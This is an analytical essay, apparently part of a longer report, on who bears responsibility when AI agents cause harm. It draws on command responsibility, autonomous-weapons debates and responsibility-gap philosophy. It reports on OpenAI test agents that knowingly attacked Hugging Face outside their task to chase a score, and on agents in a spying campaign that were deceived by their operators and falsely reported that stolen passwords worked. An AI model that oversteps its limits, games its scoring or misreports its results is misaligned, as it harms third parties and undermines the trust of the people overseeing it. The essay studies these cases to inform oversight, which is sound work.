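The appeal judgment in *Blaškić* (2004) suggests that this isn't enough. Tihomir Blaškić was a Bosnian Croat commander, and the Yugoslav tribunal's statute required that he "knew or had reason to know" of his subordinates' crimes. The trial judges had read this as "should have known". Malik and colleagues explain that the appeal judges rejected that reading, along with any standard based on negligence, and required that the commander had information available that put him on notice of offences. The appeal judges also held that a commander who orders an act is responsible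 for a resulting crime only if he was aware of a substantial likelihood that it would follow.

The Rome Statute is broader because it covers a commander who "should have known". In a preliminary ruling in the *Bemba* case in 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court described this standard as a form of negligence. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the commander ought to have tested the agents on a network with a hospital attached. Malik and colleagues think this argument is open but difficult, since a system that acts at machine speed may produce no warning before the harm. They are right about the first attack, but once the hospital has been harmed, the commander has the information he lacked. If he sends the same agents out the next day without changing anything, he will have trouble claiming that nothing put him on notice. Earlier logs could also put him on notice, since a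 military unit might receive warnings during tests, as OpenAI did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

In December 2025 the court's prosecutor published a policy on cyber-enabled crimes. According to Chatham House, the prosecutor intends to treat international crimes committed or assisted by cyber means like any others. The policy guides prosecutors but doesn't bind the judges. Ukraine's security service has said it is submitting evidence to the court about attacks on Kyivstar, the country's largest telecoms operator. It blames the attacks on a Russian military hacking unit.

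The court can try only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. War crimes require an armed conflict, but genocide and crimes against humanity don't. Ordinary espionage and theft are not among these four crimes, so on the known facts, neither command responsibility at the court nor the prosecutor's policy would apply to GTG-1002's operators or their superiors.

If an attack qualifies, prosecutors don't have to attribute it to a state, because the court tries individuals. They can also charge people who helped. Chatham House suggests that the chief executive of a hosting company could be liable for providing essential services for attacks on Ukraine, if the other elements of the crime are present. But a helper must act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, so a developer that unknowingly sold an attacker access to its model wouldn't be guilty on this basis.

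## What makes human control meaningful, and do the lessons from autonomous weapons carry over?

Command responsibility becomes an issue only after somebody has done harm. Diplomats and campaigners who work on autonomous weapons have spent more than a decade asking how much people must understand and influence a weapon before an army may use it. Many of them call for "meaningful human control", which means that people understand and influence the system enough to answer for what it does.

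The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article that requires states to check new weapons against the law, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It developed the idea in a briefing paper for a United Nations meeting of experts in 2014. According to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), that paper argued that law and military practice already contain an expectation that people control "when, where and how weapons are used", and with what effects.

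The paper also gave an example of control that isn't meaningful, in which a person presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else about the target. The person is in the loop for every shot, but their approval adds nothing because they would fire at anything that switched on the light.

### What must the person know and be able to do?

In a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed three conditions for meaningful human control of weapons. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to make sure the attack is lawful. Good design, testing and training must give them effective control in practice.

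DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, compares these conditions with three other definitions. One comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of researchers, and another from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war.

| Definition | What the person must know | Must somebody be able to intervene? |
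|---|---|---|
| ICRAC (2014) | The full situation in the target area, with time to think about the target | Yes, quickly |
| Scharre and Horowitz (2015) | Enough to make sure the attack is lawful | No |
| Article 36 (2016) | The aim, the technology and the context | Yes, in time |
| ICRC (2017) | The weapon, its surroundings and how they interact | Yes |

Under Scharre and Horowitz's conditions, an officer who fires a missile at a warship can have meaningful control even if he can't call the missile back. The freight company's engineer might also have meaningful control when she starts a test on Friday evening and goes home, provided she has tested the agent thoroughly and confined it to the company's own machines. Under the other three definitions she has none, since nobody could intervene before Monday. DiNapoli sides with Scharre and Horowitz because he thinks requiring a stop button conflicts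 with what armed forces already do. His position seems reasonable for a machine that does the same thing every time, but it is harder to defend for an agent that might escape its test environment over the weekend.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an account of meaningful human control that covers other machines as well as weapons. They adapted it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. It requires a system to pass two tests, which they call tracking and tracing.

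To pass the tracking test, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose the engineer doesn't want to disturb the payroll server on payday, because the drivers would go unpaid. The agent tracks that reason if it leaves the server alone, whether because she told it to or because it noticed the payments going out. It fails the test if it would disturb the server anyway, even if she is watching.

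To pass the tracing test, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may fairly blame them for its effects. The relevant moment can be earlier than the harm. A drunk driver can barely control the car by the time he hits somebody, but his responsibility traces back to when he was sober and decided to drink before driving home. Similarly, if the engineer's manager puts an untrained temporary clerk in front of an agent's live feed, the harm doesn't trace back to the clerk, who doesn't understand what he is looking at, but it may trace back to the manager.

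Both tests are useful for GTG-1002 because they don't involve counting steps, and the human share in that case ranges from under 1 per cent to nearly all depending on what one counts.

### Did the spies have meaningful control?

GTG-1002's operators do rather well on tracking. Their agents attacked the targets people gave them, waited at the approval gates and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators could have refused to approve a break-in if they thought the target was politically too risky. Tracking was weaker between the gates. The agents reported passwords as working when they didn't, so they responded poorly to some facts. It is also unclear whether the agents would have known if the operators had wanted to avoid leaving a hidden account in a network.

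Tracing is easier to establish. The operators built the framework, so they knew broadly what it could do. They also lied to Claude about who they were, which suggests they knew others would object.

They therefore probably had meaningful control of the campaign, although they performed very few of its steps. That control did not make the break-ins any more lawful. Control helps establish who should answer for an act, but other rules determine whether the act was allowed. A sniper who deliberately shoots a civilian has excellent control of his rifle, which is a large part of why a court can convict him of murder. The ICRC and others argue that human control is necessary for an attack to be lawful, which does not mean that it is sufficient.

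The test concerns what the system would do if somebody had a good reason to stop and acted on it, so it applies even if spies have no moral reasons for their agents to track. An operator who ignores a good reason to stop does not lose control of the system by doing so.

It is harder to say whose reasons count. Anthropic also had a reason, which was that Claude shouldn't break into other people's networks. Once the operators had deceived Claude, it tracked their reasons but not Anthropic's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include both designers and deployers among the relevant people, so the same agent can be under one party's control but not another's.

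### Did anyone control the agents that attacked Hugging Face?

OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it had no separate operator to blame. It had good reason to keep the agents inside the test, and their instructions limited them to one specified weakness. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task and attacked anyway. This is a clearer failure of tracking than if they had misunderstood the task. The agents did respond closely to the scoring that people had set up, but they treated a high score as the goal, while OpenAI wanted the score only as a measure of what its models could do.

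Tracing gives a less certain answer because different people at OpenAI knew different things. Some staff had seen warning signs by 5 July, but the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't grasped how much those signs mattered. If tracing requires one person who had put the warnings together, perhaps nobody qualifies, but if being in a position to understand them is enough, whoever restarted the tests on 7 July is a strong candidate. OpenAI may therefore have lost control of its agents while people there remained answerable for what the agents did.

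### Can control be scored?

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, turn the idea into a number for cyber operations by states. They give each system a mark from 0 to 1 for how well the state understands it, can predict it, can override it, has time to step in, and can audit it afterwards. Then they take a weighted average:

control score = 0.25 × understand + 0.25 × predict + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

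Volt Typhoon scores 0.66, the highest of eleven documented operations, and Stuxnet scores 0.44. The threshold for passing rises with the probability that the target is civilian, from 0.875 when that probability is 85 per cent to 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian, such as a hospital. None of the eleven operations reaches either threshold.

The researchers chose the weights themselves and call them illustrative. They also give the lowest mark wherever public reporting doesn't cover a point. This makes it easier to conclude that no real operation came close to meaningful control, though they present it as a bias against that conclusion. Averaging can also hide a low mark. A system with full marks on everything except an override mark of 0.6 scores 0.88 and passes the 0.875 threshold, even though, by the researchers' reasoning, it needs an override mark of about 0.93. They acknowledge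 this and recommend checking each mark separately.

The formula also shows why control and lawfulness need separate tests. A state with perfect control of its software scores 1, above the 0.98 threshold, so it passes even if it deliberately attacks a working hospital, which is illegal. Nayak and colleagues say that passing doesn't certify compliance, but their proposed treaty clause would excuse a state if its system had passed and then caused harm by acting outside its programmed limits. That is more lenient than present law, which holds a state responsible for its armed forces even when they exceed their orders.

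### Judgment or control?

The United States has repeatedly rejected proposals for meaningful human control. Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has instead required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Judgment differs from control, which means influence over what happens after a decision. An officer can judge carefully whether to launch a missile that will pick its own target, but have no control over it after launch. DiNapoli thinks US officials have sometimes read "control" too narrowly, as manual steering, and that the Pentagon already applies something like meaningful human control, though piecemeal.

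The lack of a formal definition of "appropriate levels" is intentional. As Tan explains, the United States said in 2016 that the right amount of judgment changes with the weapon's operating environment. An operator has much less time to think when a ship's gun is defending against incoming missiles than when a drone is looking for a parked truck. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

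The 2023 edition kept the standard and added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the department 90 days to review and update the directive, as part of a push to speed up military use of AI. The definitions had already drawn public attention in February, when the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Tan, writing during the review, wanted clearer definitions rather than a new system. He finds it unclear, for example, where "agentic warfare" would fall under the directive. This is a defence contractor's term for AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

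DiNapoli identifies a similar gap in the directive, which covers weapons but not software that only recommends targets. At a US Army demonstration in 2020, one system compiled data from many sources, another picked out threats and produced coordinates, and a third matched targets with weapons. None of the three was itself a weapon. GTG-1002's agents did comparable work when they surveyed networks and prepared the attacks for approval, and a rule that covered only the final step would not have applied to most of what shaped the decision.

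### Should people stop talking about loops?

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop describing humans as in, on or out of the loop. One of his reasons is that the right description depends on where one draws the loop, as it did when the engineer divided her test into phases. He gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping a distance from the car ahead.

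He also objects that the terms set no minimum for what the person contributes, so someone paying no attention is still formally in the loop. He gives the example of C-RAM, a US Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator authorises it to fire, but has so little time to decide that some writers consider the operator out of the loop in practice.

Loop language also draws attention to the operators and away from the designers of their equipment. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to a news investigation that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or installing the system is known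 to have faced consequences.

He proposes instead that control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". This definition is better than the loop terms at excluding the sleeping operator, but two honest investigators could disagree about how much understanding is enough. They can more easily check a log to see whether somebody approved a particular command at 14:03. An investigator needs both a record of what people did and an assessment of whether it amounted to control. The loop terms are useful for recording what people did, as long as nobody treats them as an assessment of control.

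### What did the experts in Geneva agree?

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. At the 2021 review conference, most governments wanted to negotiate new binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing those negotiations.

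A group of government experts under the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch then worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026, and the wording on human control changed several times. A November 2024 version would have banned the use of weapons that operate "without context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels". In den Bosch asked delegates whether the phrase allowed people to exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If so, careful instructions and limits could count as control even when nobody watches the attack.

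In January 2026 he moved the clause from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The draft that went to the final session required human judgement and control and listed four practical measures for achieving it. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep that detail. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) discusses measures such as letting only a person change a mission's targets and limits, and keeping the ability to deactivate the weapon.

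The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. It still makes control and human judgement a requirement for complying with the law of war. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The final version dropped references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

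Those last four words matter for tracking and tracing. It is hard to show that a weapon responds to people's reasons if nobody has to make it predictable. Traceability here means being able to reconstruct what the weapon did, which an investigator usually needs to do before tracing an outcome to a responsible person. Part of the idea survives, since in den Bosch says the agreed measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and likely effects (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

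Governments also disagree about what they accepted. Shortly before the experts adopted the report, Türkiye said for the record that the references to control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript of the session.

In den Bosch recorded a stricter definition of autonomous weapons, based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In Tan's account of US practice, by contrast, policy matters as much as technology. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself but whose operator makes the final decision to attack. The Pentagon's terms make it semi-autonomous when it is used that way, but it looks autonomous if judged by capability. GTG-1002's framework is similarly hard to classify, because its operators kept approval gates but the agents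 might have been just as capable without them.

### Why is there still no treaty?

The parties met again in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, but the conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a weaker compromise. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that experts now have two years to "elaborate" an instrument. Anews adds that they may recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

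Supporters of binding rules outnumber opponents, but a majority is not enough when decisions require consensus. By September, 76 states had backed a move to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, or about 55 per cent of its members. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. In October, 163 states approved a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for the negotiation of an instrument. These three counts measure support for slightly different proposals.

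Supporters mainly argue that existing law leaves too much open. Austria warned the preparatory meeting in September about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would reliably spare civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers.

Russia replies that the law of war already fully applies, that it has seen no convincing case for extra restrictions, and that these weapons could reduce harm. It accepts human control but wants each state to choose its form. The United States also argues that existing law is enough. Türkiye doesn't want the experts' work to lead to a binding instrument either. China's position is less clear. In 2021 it supported a ban on using such weapons, and in September 2026 it asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

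The opponents are right that existing law applies, since a state can't escape responsibility by saying that a machine chose the target. But they also resist saying what control the law requires, which weakens their position. If each state decides for itself, one could claim that having a person approve a target every two seconds is sufficient control, and another state would have no agreed standard to cite in objecting. The supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the countries building the most advanced weapons might not join.

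### Which lessons carry over to cyberattacks?

A treaty along these lines would not have covered GTG-1002 or the Hugging Face intrusion, because the experts limited their text to the law of war and neither intrusion has any known link to an armed conflict. The ideas may still be useful, particularly those about what makes human supervision meaningful.

The lesson about speed carries over only partly. A former C-RAM operator said that the person's limited role was close to "the limits of what humans can react to". Agents can delete a file just as quickly, but whole intrusions tend to take longer. OpenAI had about three days to stop its agents before they first stole Hugging Face's internal data, far longer than a missile crew would have. Its problem was noticing what the agents were doing, so faster alarms would help agents' supervisors more than faster reactions would.

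The lesson about scale carries over better. Israel's military has used a system called the Gospel to recommend bombing targets in Gaza to human analysts. According to press reports that DiNapoli cites, the military often ran out of targets in earlier conflicts, but with AI it could find new ones faster than it could attack them. Some of the reports questioned the quality of those targets and warned of greater danger to civilians. In both fields, software can produce proposals faster than people can assess them, so the reviewer either delays action or approves proposals without properly assessing them. Delay protects more people, although commanders and employers will usually press for faster approval.

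The problem of nominal approval carries over from autonomous weapons to AI agents almost unchanged. Article 36's imaginary operator and the paid testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment made much the same mistake. So did the Patriot director, who ordered launchers to be readied without realising that one of them would then fire.

Unpredictability also carries over, including the way it can undermine approvals already given. Tan imagines a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatter for cover before the drones arrive. This raises the questions of whether the drones should hunt the tanks one by one and whether the commander is responsible if they hit something else. The freight company could face the same problem if it moved its payroll system to a supplier's machine after the engineer had approved the test. The agent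 would still be pursuing the target she named, but on a computer she had no right to test.

To address a similar problem, the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may take children to school in the afternoon, so a machine shouldn't choose which buses to attack. For the engineer, the equivalent would be a list of machines that certainly belong to her company, with everything else off limits even if it looks connected to the job. This kind of limit doesn't require anyone to be watching at the right moment, but it works only if the software enforces the list, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew their limits and ignored them.

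### Where does the comparison break down?

The definitions of meaningful human control assume a user who wants to obey the law but might fail. Scharre and Horowitz want operators to have enough information to make sure an attack is lawful, but GTG-1002's operators already had enough to know their attack was unlawful. Better logs and a faster stop button would have helped them spy more effectively. Standards of control can therefore help with lawful testers such as OpenAI, the AI Security Institute and the freight company, and with armed forces that take the law seriously. Against criminals, they are mostly useful after an attack, for working out who was in charge.

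Weapons are also easier to count than AI agents. An army can lock up a Patriot battery and an inspector can look at it, but anyone can copy the software that runs an agent, and some of it is free. This difference is shrinking as weapons become cheaper. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless governments ban them. Even so, someone still has to build and deliver a drone, whereas they can send an agent to another country within seconds.

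Much of the case for requiring a human decision before every lethal strike rests on the fact that death is irreversible. Damage to computers is often reversible. A company can restore deleted records from a backup, for example, so it makes little sense to demand as much control over every command as over every missile. But some cyberattacks do permanent harm. Stolen secrets can't be made secret again, and an attack that shuts down a hospital may kill patients before anyone restores the system. The level of human control should therefore depend more on the likely harm and whether it can be repaired than on whether the software counts as a weapon.

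The developer's role is a larger difference. A company that sells a missile can't usually watch each launch or disable the missile in flight. Anthropic could see GTG-1002's messages and ban its accounts, so it could cut off the agents without the operators' cooperation. Most writing on meaningful human control describes a single chain of command, with no place for an outsider who can switch the weapon off. In a cyberattack, that outsider may be the only party that both can stop the agents and wants to.

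That advantage has limits, since a developer may notice an attack too late, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machines has no developer watching. A developer's ability to stop an attack also raises the question of who should have control. Governments may welcome a private company that can cut off foreign spies but be much less happy when it restricts their own armed forces, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed.

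## Does automation leave harm for which no one is responsible?

An AI agent can cause harm that nobody intended and nobody could have stopped in time. If people are responsible only for what they control, it may seem that no one is responsible for that harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) described it for machines that learn, and *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) used it to argue against autonomous weapons.

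### The argument in five premises

Put together, the two papers argue roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for harm only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, the facts that mattered.
2. The developer of a learning machine can't control or predict everything it does after release.
3. The person who puts it to work can't either.
4. The machine itself can't be responsible.
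5. It is unacceptable for serious harm to have nobody responsible for it.

The first four premises lead to the responsibility gap, and the fifth makes it a problem. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines, so it must find moral and legal ways to deal with the gap. Sparrow thinks armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons.

Premise 1 combines what Kiener (2025) calls the control condition and the epistemic, or knowledge, condition. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle controls what she does but does not know that the drug is wrong.

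Matthias supports premises 2 and 3 with the example of a rover on Mars. A technician steers it by radio, the signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society shares the cost. In a second version, the rover steers itself, using what it has learned about the terrain since landing. The operator didn't choose the route, and the programmer can say that the program was sound and that the mistake came from experience the rover gained on Mars.

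AI agents only partly fit Matthias's description. The model behind an agent usually stays the same while the agent works, so it doesn't learn in quite the sense Matthias meant. But the agent's actions depend on what it reads, which no developer can fully foresee. Agents often write down their reasons, so investigators have more evidence than Matthias expected from a neural network.

Sparrow imagines a drone that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong target, and the commander didn't choose the target. Punishing the drone would be pointless unless it could suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but can't bear full moral responsibility for them.

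He also concedes that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who gives the order is responsible for stray shells. The responsibility gap opens only when the machine really chooses its own targets. The agents that attacked Hugging Face chose a target nobody had given them, but they did so to pass a test that OpenAI had set. That seems closer to artillery than to a soldier with his own aims, though it differs from a typical stray shell.

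### Is it enough to have taken the risk?

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts that responsibility requires control, but thinks premise 3 is wrong about where that control lies. On his account, a person controls an outcome when, in all similar situations, it would happen if she gave a certain order and wouldn't happen if she didn't.

Suppose the freight company's engineer starts her agent and it deletes the supplier's records. She didn't control that deletion, because the same order might not have affected the supplier on another evening. But she did control whether anyone was exposed to the risk, since no agent would have run without her order. Himmelreich would hold her answerable for taking that risk. He gives the example of a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but that doesn't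 excuse him.

Matthias had already dismissed a similar reply in a footnote. Knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, he writes, is no guarantee against a particular error, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. Anthropic's tests, in which about one run in 47,000 led to an incident, show why this is too quick. If each of the 141,006 runs carried that risk independently:

chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − 1/47,000)^141,006 ≈ 95 per cent

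Nobody could have predicted which run would go wrong, but anyone who knew the rate of incidents could have been almost sure that some run would. Nobody knew that rate beforehand, though, and the incidents weren't really independent, because they had shared causes. So for the first organisation to have such an incident, the difficulty is mostly a lack of knowledge, since it could always have decided not to run the tests.

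Himmelreich's reply leaves part of the gap open because being answerable isn't the same as deserving blame. He imagines a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, but the climber and a ranger die. The leader owes everyone an explanation but may not deserve blame, since the decision may have been a good one. Himmelreich's argument also covers only people who had a real choice about whether to deploy the machine.

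Peter Königs, in a 2022 article, challenges premises 3 and 5. He asks defenders of the gap to say exactly when it arises, given that people can be responsible for deploying a risky machine, and why it would be so bad. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap. He treats responsibility as a set of practices, such as asking for reasons and correcting behaviour, that people can adapt to new kinds of machine. This loosens premise 1 and partly rejects premise 4. But correcting behaviour may not satisfy victims. Retraining a model may well prevent a second attack, but the victim of the first might reasonably want more.

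### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the argument uses "responsible" too loosely. They accept that premises 1 to 4 can sometimes leave nobody to blame, but deny that blame is all that matters. They distinguish four gaps:

- A culpability gap: nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- A moral accountability gap: the people involved can't explain to one another why it happened.
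- A public accountability gap: officials can't explain a decision to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor runs the software.
- An active responsibility gap: people who ought to prevent harm don't realise that it is their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

The last gap can arise before anything goes wrong, and may have done so when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Clearer duties and the authority to halt a test might have helped, whether or not those employees deserve blame.

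The gaps also need different remedies. Software that explains an agent's decisions may help an investigator, but it won't make a busy engineer stop a test. Making companies pay even when they are not at fault helps victims, but doesn't by itself tell them what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call faith in a single technical or legal fix "solutionism". They would instead design whole organisations for meaningful human control, defined by tracking and tracing.

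They also reject Matthias's view that learning machines are the source of the problem. Large companies and government departments caused harm with no clear culprit long before AI. Agents make the problem worse by adding steps that are hard to predict or explain.

### Can society live with some gaps?

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller deny premise 5 in some cases. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller point out that a bridge can collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and that society accepts this. They would accept the same from machines if the risk of failure is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care, which engineers have for bridges but people are still debating for AI.

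John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody, and the person who decides has to live with it. Handing such a choice to a machine could spare people that burden. This argument might apply to a hospital with too few ventilators, but it does little to excuse most cyberattacks. OpenAI faced no tragic choice about Hugging Face, because it could have stopped the test.

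The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof starts from what victims need. In *War Torts* (2016), she accepts that an autonomous weapon might seriously violate the law of war without anyone having the mental state required for a war crime. She proposes holding states responsible for such violations, which she calls "war torts", much as a company can owe compensation without having committed a crime. In a 2022 article, she extends the idea to civilians harmed by lawful attacks, to whom states currently owe nothing.

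Crootof can accept the first four premises as claims about individual guilt. She denies that victims must go without a remedy when no individual is guilty, which makes premise 5 less pressing. But her proposal covers only armed conflict, so it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face or the victims of GTG-1002. A state might also treat the payments as a cost of using a weapon it ought to withdraw.

### The supervisor who takes the blame

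Sparrow recognised that closing the responsibility gap by blaming the commanding officer could also be unjust, because it could punish him for something he couldn't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it.

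On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if needed, so she was on the loop. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to stay off while Uber's software was driving, and had stopped putting a second employee in the car.

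The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety planning, supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency. A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

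Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. The board thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she had some control. But Uber had designed a job that required long periods of watching a machine that usually worked, which people are bad at. She also had no say in whether the car was ready for public roads. She is the only person with a criminal conviction, though she had much less influence over the test than the managers who designed it.

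If the dangerous command had been real, the paid testers who approved it would have been convenient crumple zones. A company could have pointed to the approval in its log and said that a human had authorised the damage. Senior people can also use automation to avoid blame. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) says the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use AI as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgment.

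A civil jury can divide blame more finely than a criminal court can. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla blamed McGee alone, because he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator, and said it would appeal.

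The *Benavides* verdict shows that a company can be held liable for a system it designed even when the human supervising it was careless. The verdict is a weaker guide to how courts would treat a cyberattack, because they compensate deaths more readily than most of the financial losses from a break-in.

### The problem of many hands

More than two parties usually contribute to what an agent does. Suppose the freight company's agent again deletes the supplier's records. The developer trained the agent to keep trying when something blocks it. The company's IT department gave the agent a password that also worked on the supplier's machines. The engineer approved the next phase after reading a second agent's summary, which left out the address. So many people contributed that it is hard to say who is responsible, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Krook adds that even an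 agent's instructions can have several sources, including the developer's standing rules, the user's request and messages from other agents.

When automation causes harm, many people are often responsible for the same harm. If the developer, the IT department and the engineer were all a little careless, they all deserve some blame. Kiener argues that AI creates this abundance of responsibility rather than leaving nobody responsible, though victims may still struggle to get any one person to admit it. Shares of compensation have to add up to 100 per cent, as they did in *Benavides*, but several people can each be fully to blame, just as two burglars who carry a safe out together are both fully guilty of stealing it.

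Responsibility is harder to assign if each person had one piece of information and nobody put the pieces together, as may have happened at OpenAI. It may then be fairer to blame the organisation than any one employee.

The problem of many hands also affects Himmelreich's definition of control, because he assumes that each commander has a separate area of command. If either of two managers would have started the same agent, then by his definition neither controls whether it runs, because the other would have started it anyway. Excusing both would be absurd, so control can't be measured by looking at each person alone.

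### Three kinds of attack

Whether there is really a responsibility gap depends on whether proof, blame or compensation is missing. The gap is one of proof if it would be clear whom to blame once investigators knew every fact, and one of blame if nobody would deserve blame even then. A gap of compensation means that the victim is left with the loss, whoever is at fault.

| Kind of attack | Gap of blame? | Gap of proof? | Gap of compensation? |
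|---|---|---|---|
| Directed by people | No | Often, about who they were | Usually, if they are out of reach |
| Directed, but the agent exceeds the plan | Rarely | Often, about what the order covered | Usually, for the same reason |
| Ordered by nobody | Sometimes | Often, because the company holds the evidence | Often, even if everyone knows what happened |

In the GTG-1002 attack, human operators chose the targets and approved the break-ins, so premise 3 is false for them. They are no less blameworthy if the public doesn't know their names and their victims have little chance of holding them to account. Similarly, in Krook's scenario of an anonymous user, nobody can show what the user intended if nobody can identify him, but he presumably knows what he intended.

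In the second kind of attack, the sales manager orders his agent to steal a customer list, and the agent also wipes a server. He didn't choose to wipe anything, but he sent an unreliable machine into somebody else's network, and he had none of the rescue leader's good reasons for taking a risk. That seems enough to blame him morally. A criminal court may still acquit him of the more serious damage offence if the prosecution can't prove the required fault element. Such an acquittal would reveal a gap in what the law can punish, but it wouldn't be a good reason to think that nobody was responsible.

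The philosophers' argument is strongest for attacks that nobody ordered, but the Hugging Face case is a poor example of it. People at OpenAI had warnings and restarted the tests, so somebody there probably deserves blame, even if it is unclear how to divide it. A real gap in blame could arise if a company isolated its agents, watched them constantly and stopped them within a minute, but one still got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. The company would have to explain why it took the risk, but perhaps nobody would have done anything wrong. This resembles Matthias's rover, except that society doesn't automatically share the loss. If nobody was negligent, present law will often leave the victim to bear it.

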